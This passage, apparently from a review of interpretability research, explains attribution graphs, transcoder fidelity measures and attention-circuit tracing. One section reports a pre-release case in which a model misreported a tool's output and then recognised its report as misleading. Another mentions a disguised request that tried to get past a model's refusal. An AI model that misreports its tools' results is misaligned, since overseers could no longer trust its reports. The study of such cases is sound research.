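In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word and, through features that are active before comparisons, to the word "like". They therefore seemed to influence the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a different word in place of "like", one that led towards "habit".

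The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature, taken from another poem, at each token position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. If the added feature just made the model more likely to say "green", the intervention should have worked at least as well near the end of the line. The result is good evidence that information stored at the newline helps determine a word several tokens later.

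In a broader test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme because the injection overrode the rhyme scheme. The 70% therefore measures how well an intervention can control the line, not how often Haiku plans.

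Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The CLT may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. "Planning" here means only that candidate words become active early and shape what follows. The experiments don't show the model comparing the candidates or checking that a good line could lead to them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, examines the same couplet with an activation oracle, a copy of a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. From the activations at the newline token, the oracle described a children's rhyme that would probably end with "rabbit". This is consistent with planning, but the oracle is itself a language model and could have inferred "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and the rhyme in those activations.

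### From one prompt to all prompts

Each of these graphs covers a single prompt. To find a circuit that holds for every prompt, Ameisen and colleagues turned to connections between features that do not depend on the prompt. When a source feature s affects a target t at the same token, without passing through attention or another feature, its effect per unit of activation is the virtual weight

V(s→t) = e(t) · Σₗ d(s, l)

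This is the edge formula without the matrix P(l), whose attention routes vary from prompt to prompt.

But many large virtual weights have no function. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. They call such connections interference weights. These weights appear because of superposition. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so most pairs of their vectors have a nonzero dot product, as with the five concepts stored in two dimensions.

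Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main reason for studying one prompt at a time was to avoid interference weights. On a single prompt, inactive features can be ignored, along with their stray connections. Discarding small virtual weights is no substitute, because useful and useless weights overlap in size.

Another approach is to check which features are active together in real text. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a factor calculated from many tokens:

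TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. E is an average over tokens, and the fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. Suppose the game-name feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 from a frisbee feature and 2 from a tax-law feature. If the frisbee feature has an activation of 3 whenever the game-name feature is active, its TWERA is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the tax-law feature is never active when the game-name feature is, its TWERA is 0, despite the larger virtual weight. Reordering the real connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable.

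TWERA can rank a tiny virtual weight highly just because the two features it connects are often active together. And if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so TWERA gives a low score to a connection that may be important.

These difficulties mostly did not arise with arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, which removed most unrelated features without any weighting. Most virtual weights between the remaining features made sense. Features for a particular number fed lookup-table features, which fed sum features and then the answer, as in the graph for 36 + 59. The plots also showed exactly how each feature behaved on every problem, so the researchers did not have to infer this from samples of text. When they had labelled the features from text alone, they had made many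 mistakes, such as taking a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Features for different kinds of refusal, for example, can't be checked against a complete list of inputs in this way.

Later work on a very small model suggests that interference is only part of the obstacle. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote it out as about 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing that weight improved the model's predictions, which confirmed that it was interference. The earlier work on Haiku had inferred interference only from features that were never active together.

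Turner and colleagues then ranked every virtual weight by its effect on the output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss, which measures prediction error, by only about 0.01 from around 3.3. But about 100 million weights remained, over 30 times the model's original parameter count. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering alone is unlikely to produce a readable model, and that researchers probably need to find better units than these features.

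### Later uses on Claude models

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour in models before release. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 when the correct answer to a problem was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception had raised the possibility that it was lying deliberately. The graph indicated that the model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, and that attention to this earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. But features for deception became active after it had given the answer. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't intend to deceive when it substituted the number, but then recognised its report as misleading.

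In another case, the same model repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 during training, then wrote 48. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested memorisation. Training records showed that the model had been rewarded for the wrong answer of 48, which supported this explanation. The system card does not describe interventions on either graph. Both graphs also used features learned by a different kind of network, the weakly causal crosscoder, so tests of CLT graphs are only indirect evidence that these graphs are accurate.

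Global weights have also helped to distinguish similar features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. Only one affected the model's answer when it had to name the colour of grass. In the TWERA weights, that feature was connected to features for colour words, and the other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. They therefore predicted that suppressing this second feature would change the model's answer about the hexadecimal value of green. When they suppressed it, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

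They then had Claude Opus 4.7 predict which feature in each of ten small groups would affect a given answer. They scored the position of the correct feature from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated each feature. Adding each feature's strongest TWERA connections improved the score to 0.381. The gain is modest and the test was small, but the result suggests that some global weights contain useful information outside arithmetic.

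## How closely attribution graphs match the model

Anthropic's published case studies were successes, so we can't judge from them how accurate a typical attribution graph is. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their method on larger sets of prompts. Some of these tests compare what the replacement model and the original compute on the same text. Others compare the effects of making the same change inside both models. This second kind matters more for an explanation, because the edges of a graph are claims about cause and effect.

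### Matching outputs

The simplest test is whether the replacement model, run without error terms, gives the same most likely next token as the original model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models agreed on 50% of prompts.

The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. Ameisen and colleagues kept only passages whose next token the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For example, one patent description ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The confidence limit excludes predictions that almost any stand-in would get right. Including them would probably have raised the score, so the 50% is not the rate of agreement on ordinary text.

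The test is strict because a bad error in any layer can change the answer, but it compares only the top token. Barez and colleagues point out that comparing the full probabilities might lead to a different conclusion. They also note that the result comes from a small model and short passages, and they recommend that researchers check the match again on the model and task they want to explain.

Reconstruction error measures the CLT's accuracy one layer at a time. The CLT receives the original model's activations, and the researchers compare its estimates with the true MLP outputs. If the estimates matched exactly, the error would be 0%.

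| Model | CLT features | Reconstruction error | Activation L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The CLT for Haiku has more features active on each token than the one for the 18-layer model, but its error is almost twice as large, so most of Anthropic's case studies rely on the less accurate CLT. Errors also build up across layers. In the 18-layer model, an average error of 11.5% was enough to change the top token on half of the test prompts.

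### How much comes from the errors

Adding the error terms makes the outputs match the model's exactly, so researchers need another way to tell how much the CLT explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. They start from the matrix they use for graph pruning, which lists each input's share of the influence on a node, with the shares for each node adding up to one.

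Suppose a graph has only three nodes: the token "Digital", a feature for words that start with D, and the answer. The feature gets all its input from the token. The answer gets 0.75 of its input from the feature and 0.25 directly from the token. In the matrix A, each row is a node that receives input and each column is a node that supplies it:

| | Token | Feature | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
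| Feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Squaring A gives the strengths of the two-step paths. The only one runs from the token through the feature to the answer, and its strength is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. No path has more than two steps, so the influence matrix B is A + A². The token's influence on the answer is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the feature's is 0.75. For a large graph, the formula B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, gives the sum A + A² + A³ + … without computing each power.

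Now suppose that an error node supplies 0.4 of the feature's input and the token supplies the other 0.6. The token's influence on the answer falls to 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70, and the error node's is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes, so here it is 0.70.

The completeness score is instead the average share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence. In the example, the answer has a share and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.75. Completeness is therefore (1 + 0.45) / 1.75, or about 0.83.

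Completeness is the more lenient score because it gives credit for a partly explained path. If error nodes supplied a tenth of the input at every step of a seven-step chain, completeness would be 0.9, but only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of the influence would trace back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". After pruning at the default settings, the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The longer paths in PLT graphs probably explain much of the gap. On another prompt, the average path from the input to the answer had 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT. Across 260 prompts, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved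 the scores more than any other change of method, while adding more features helped less and less.

A graph can have a high replacement score even if its paths differ from the ones the model uses. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT graph's paths are shorter because they leave out part of the mechanism.

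### What pruning costs

Pruning lowers both scores because Ameisen and colleagues count every removed node as an error. They pruned the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds. The default threshold, 0.8, keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the answer.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
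| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes lowers the score less than removing later ones. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by only 0.04, whereas going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500, much more than it reduces the number of nodes.

The diagrams in the case studies contain even less than the pruned graphs. They leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams because these omissions would make a low score hard to interpret, so there is no measure of how much of the model's behaviour a published diagram explains.

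### Responding to a change

To test whether the graphs predict cause and effect, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the answer, which includes multi-step paths, predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the answer did, so following those paths adds useful information. Both measures were better predictors than the feature's activation.

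They then compared the influence of earlier features on later ones with how much the later features changed when they ablated the earlier ones. Across these pairs of features, the average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It is 1 if pairs with more influence always show larger effects, and close to 0 if there is no such pattern.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify the pairs that matter, but it doesn't test everything an edge represents. It compares rankings, which give little information about the size of an effect. Influence also has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute change. A graph could therefore score well even if it showed excitation where one feature actually suppressed another. Some of the agreement also follows from the experiment's design, since constrained patching with frozen attention almost forces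 direct effects to match the graph.

In a broader test, the researchers compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They froze attention in both models, applied the same perturbation at one token position, and measured how the activations changed at each later layer. They tried adding random vectors, adding features' encoder vectors, and perturbing an earlier feature. They consider the last of these the most realistic.

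One layer after the intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two figures are consistent, because the squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times their squared length. In the detailed results, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

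The mismatch grew over the following layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size soon became very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Larger CLTs also seemed to do slightly worse on direction. They reconstructed the original activations more accurately, but this did not make the replacement model respond more like the original. PLTs had similar cosine similarities, although errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

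These results are weaker than the successful interventions in the case studies suggest. In those experiments, the researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked whether other groups rose or fell, and used the range of layers with the largest effect. Predicting how a single feature will respond several layers later is much harder. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement.

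### Why an exact match can still mislead

A local replacement model can match every activation on a prompt and still respond wrongly to an intervention, partly because its error terms are constants. Suppose an MLP computes 3x but the CLT's approximation is 2x + 1. On a prompt where x is 2, the true output is 6 and the estimate is 5, so an error term of 1 corrects the total. If an intervention raises x to 4, the MLP outputs 12, but the local replacement model outputs 9 + 1 = 10 because its error term is still the correction for x = 2.

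A CLT can also be wrong about causes without making any errors on ordinary text. Suppose the original model computes 3x, the CLT computes 3w, and x always equals w in ordinary text. The CLT then gives the right output on every prompt and needs no error term. However, raising x alone changes the model's output but not the CLT's. Transcoders trained on some toy networks fit the outputs well but compute them differently from the networks.

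The frozen rescaling factors can distort the size of an effect. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the original model divides it by a measure of its size. If an intervention doubled the whole stream, this divisor would double too, and the layer would receive the same input as before. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so its layer would receive twice the input. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the sizes of effects diverged so much while their directions remained related. Barez and colleagues also warn that attributions become unfaithful when an intervention would substantially change the rescaling factors.

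### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of a computation that a researcher wants to understand. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro to search for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal features got their input. They point out that the prompt was very unlike typical text, and a CLT is likely to predict badly on such prompts. People often use unusual text to try to get around a model's safeguards, so this limitation affects a case where explanations would be especially valuable.

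Standard attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them.

Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", and examining features that were active on at least one set of prompts. A researcher can add an inactive feature to a graph, but must first guess which of tens of millions might matter. One suggestion is to ablate active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

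### Testing hand-made groups

Researchers group features by hand partly because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features tended to be more specific in larger CLTs. The researcher therefore chooses which features belong in a "say during" group, and these may differ between prompts. Some features in a group may also have unrelated roles. For example, one in the "Michael Jordan" group responded more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers did not score how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

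*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces some of this judgement with fixed rules. It measures each feature's activation on four or five short prompts that vary the concepts in the original prompt. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, and one that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" goes into a "say capital" group. The choice of rules is still subjective, but anyone who applies them will get the same groups.

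They tried this on the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The rules put 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated graph scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it had only 21 features in five groups. Keeping more features tends to raise both scores, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the automatic groups are more accurate.

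An intervention test found little difference between the automatic and hand-made feature groups. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for each state, and amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin features to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-made ones. Intervening on random features never produced "Austin".

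Birardi and Paulo then attempted all 2,450 swaps between the 50 states. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of them. It did so in only 0.7% when they used random sets with the same number of features in each layer, and in 4.2% when they used sets chosen for their influence in the graph. Neither the number of features nor their overall influence therefore explains the result. The experiment also let attention change, so unlike constrained patching, it did not force direct effects to appear.

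The 72.8% success rate is still optimistic because, for each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked when the default failed. The random sets got a similar search, so the comparison is fair, but the rate isn't typical of a single attempt. Some combinations also amplified features for the target capital itself, so success didn't always depend on the intermediate step. Under the same rules, success varied widely across other subjects. Swaps between fictional characters, which should change the name of the book's author, succeeded 77.8% of the time. Swaps between products, which should change the name of the company's founder, succeeded 41.7% of the time, and swaps between paintings, which should change the painter's first name, 18.9%.

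### Results on open models

Anthropic's open-source library, Circuit Tracer, let other researchers repeat the work on models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025) describe the early results in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a report by researchers at five organisations. The graphs reproduced many of the original findings and were generally sensible, but they often had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. On GPT-2, CLTs usually had better replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically better.

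In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library for training CLTs and building graphs. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, and explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. One CLT for Llama, with about a million features, took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs, so a university laboratory could do circuit tracing, at least on small models.

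Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen3 models store facts from conversations, update them, and use them to answer questions. They report that replacement models built from PLTs chose the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, and on 97.3% for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

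The two tests differed, so their results don't show that the Qwen3 replacement models are twice as accurate as the one for Anthropic's 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues excluded predictions with at least 80% confidence, whereas Mao and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the model fewer plausible answers. In the updating stage, for example, the only valid answers are ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether they removed the error terms for this test, and keeping them would guarantee that the outputs match.

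The distinction matters because Mao and colleagues found no clear circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they use the 98.7% agreement on the top token to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That agreement can't rule them out, since the features might still miss the relevant steps. Their ablations are more informative about the circuits they did find. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they ablated either ten features from the fact-extraction circuit or ten random features from the same layers, and the effects on the answer's probability differed by 0.70.

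The main percentages from these studies measure different things:

| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | Same top token, without error terms | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3 | Same top token on memory prompts | 97.3–98.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Influence that starts at the prompt | about 80% |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | State swaps that gave the intended capital | 72.8% |

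The same measure can give different results depending on the prompts, the number of active features and the amount of pruning. For example, the replacement score of 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt came from a single pruned graph, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.8 in the table.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. In an experiment that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath include in their joint report, researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20. But it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the graphs traced slightly less of the model's output back to the prompt.

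## What is lost when attention is held fixed

More accurate transcoders would shrink the error nodes in an attribution graph, but with attention frozen, the graph would still not show why information moved from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which this omission matters little, but they also describe prompts for which it makes the graph almost useless.

### Two graphs that leave out the main step

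One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the answer. The model evidently copied the name, as a reader could guess without the graph, but nothing in the graph explains why attention went to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

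The likely mechanism is induction, which continues a repeated sequence as it went before. Researchers had already explained induction in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the token before it and writes "the last token was Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally". In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Aunt" forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name. The matching happens in the QK circuit, and the graph omits it because attention is held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that on this prompt their method could be considered a step backwards.

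The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this answer mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. When they activated these features on option C, the model answered "C". In another experiment, they froze the attention patterns, and the answer could no longer change.

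The rest of their account was conjecture. They suggested that a "need answer" feature at the end of the prompt might supply the query, that the "correct answer" features might supply the key, and that a head might then copy the letter. But they did not know whether "need answer" features exist, whether the "correct answer" features affect any head's keys directly, or whether one particular head does the copying. The model might also mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that mark to find the letter.

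### Splitting an attention score between features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part to the graphs. Their method relies on the form of an attention score before the softmax:

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

Here x(q) is the residual stream at the position that attends, x(k) is the stream at the position it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each stream vector as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

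score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) aⱼ(k) · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for the biases and errors

where aᵢ(q) and aⱼ(k) are the activations of features i and j at the two positions, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their vectors. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution.

They applied it to a longer version of the first prompt, in which the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". The table shows how the score from the last "Mary" to "Sue" might break down, with invented numbers:

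| Query side, at "Mary" | Key side, at "Sue" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | "token after Mary" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| "Mary" (2) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "token after Mary" (2) | 3 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Bias | All features | 0.4 |
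| Score | | 5.7 |

In Haiku's real scores, too, the two matching pairs contributed independently and the mixed pairs contributed little. The model therefore attended to "Sue" for at least two separate reasons, though Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification.

Because of the softmax, the attention a position receives depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If the only alternative to "Sue" is the first "Mary", with a score of 3.7, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. Removing the largest contribution to the score of "Sue", 3.6, would cut its share to 17%, but so would adding 3.6 to the score of "Mary". A full explanation must therefore include why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they have to look through them by hand for the ones that matter.

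### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so a researcher must first know which heads carried an edge. This is hard to calculate in the original graphs because a signal can take many routes. If each layer has 10 heads, a signal can cross a layer in 11 ways, through one of the heads or past all of them. Across five layers, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible routes.

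Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer as the nodes, in place of CLT features. Every edge then spans a single layer and passes through at most one head. The part of an edge from feature s to feature t that head h carries is its head loading:

loading = a(s) · a(t) · (v(t)ᵀ Oₕ Vₕ v(s)) · shareₕ

Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices, and shareₕ is its attention from t's position to s's. High loadings identify the heads to examine, and QK attribution then shows which features made those heads attend to s's position.

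This choice brings back the problem that transcoders were meant to solve, because edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. But when Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that model the output of the attention layers, errors built up so much across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the repaired graphs showed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, not only to a literal match with "Aunt". The earlier heads, which marked the "Sally" position as containing an aunt's name, matched "first name" features with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This is a looser form of induction than the one in small models. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of token position, which probably matters when a text names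 several aunts.

To test the account, they changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features help direct attention, since the information available for copying stayed the same.

For the multiple-choice question, QK attribution confirmed that "correct answer" features act on the key side of a fairly small set of heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, much like the "need answer" feature that Ameisen and colleagues had guessed at. The query bias also contributed, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts. Kamath and colleagues supported the mechanism with interventions that weakened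 the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C. They traced those features back to features about 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The method also revealed a mechanism that the researchers had not expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The answer depended on which attention heads attended from the colour to "banana". One set did so when the two fitted together, and another when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In both banana questions, generic noun features and "banana" features fed the features that led to the answer, and the differences between them didn't explain why the answers differed. An ordinary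 attribution graph would have hidden the role of the heads, because it adds up the contributions of all of them.

### A challenge to the "correct answer" account

A token cannot receive information from later tokens, so if a prompt lists the options before the question, the model cannot identify the correct option when it processes them. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this case with Llama 3 models, using three combinations of model and question type that reached at least 90% accuracy in both orders. On easy science questions, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 98.6% correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders, which suggests that the model uses one mechanism for both, and that this mechanism cannot depend on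 marking the correct option in advance.

The theoretical point is sound, but the evidence from the heads is weaker. A head can do the same job with different features in different contexts. Luger and colleagues found this when they studied how a Haiku head from the multiple-choice circuit behaves on ordinary text. The head also helped classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. Each time it copied content the model had marked as relevant, but the features in its queries and keys were different. The Llama heads could likewise be using "correct answer" features in one order and something else in the other. The post acknowledges this possibility, and its experiments did not include Haiku.

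The other mechanism could be a mark that binds each letter to its option. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, and finds some that correspond to binding in large language models. This makes a binding mark plausible, but doesn't show that Haiku uses one for multiple choice.

### When many heads share one job

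In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so in its place. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. A list of the heads that carried an edge may therefore leave out heads that would take over if those heads were changed.

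The number of feature pairs adds to the difficulty. With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to rank for a single head. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* proposed learning a mask that keeps only the few pairs that matter. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues suggested learning query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with just one key feature.

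Even a short list of pairs for each head could mislead if the real unit is spread over several heads. Such spreading is called attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition among neurons. Jermyn and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer model with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between tokens along a learned mixture of one layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times the activation L0 to reach the same error, and its features looked less coherent. A sparse autoencoder they trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half the activation L0 of two autoencoders trained on the layers separately, so the units may also extend across layers.

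Both comparisons are indirect, because a mixture of heads could fit better just by being more flexible. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that researchers can make little sense of by studying any single head, but can understand by studying several heads together.

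The researchers did find the reverse, a head with several unrelated functions. One early head in Haiku helps track the width of a line of text, links the pieces of long words, and links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". QK attributions on individual years were correct for those examples, but they wrongly suggested that the head covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

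### Replacing attention with sparse parts

If whole heads are the wrong units, researchers could replace attention layers, as they already do with MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team could not get the training to work well.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) takes this further with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Lorsa has thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at a time, and each head writes along a single direction. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, it learns its own query and key matrices, which groups of heads share. The paper reports that Lorsa finds cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction.

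In April 2026, their group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, released Lorsa layers for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Each layer has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active at a time. The group combined these layers with transcoders into what it calls a complete replacement model, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes. The model's graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that made it attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia's announcement features a new graph of the Dallas prompt among the examples.

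These graphs explain what frozen attention leaves unexplained, but only for the replacement model. Neuronpedia gives no figures for how closely that model matches Qwen3, which is a pressing concern because errors in attention and errors in the MLPs can now compound. Luger and colleagues also doubt that heads with a single output direction can stand in for every real head. An induction head can copy almost any name, but a Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so one behaviour is split across many Lorsa heads. The queries and keys in a Lorsa head can still be as complicated as those in an ordinary head.

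Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then using cross-layer transcoders to draw the graphs. Across ten pruned graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attribution. In one case, five heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The sample is small and the tasks are simple, but the reduction is large. It applies to the retrained GPT-2, and the original may still use more than forty heads for the same task.

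## Small networks whose mechanisms transcoders get wrong

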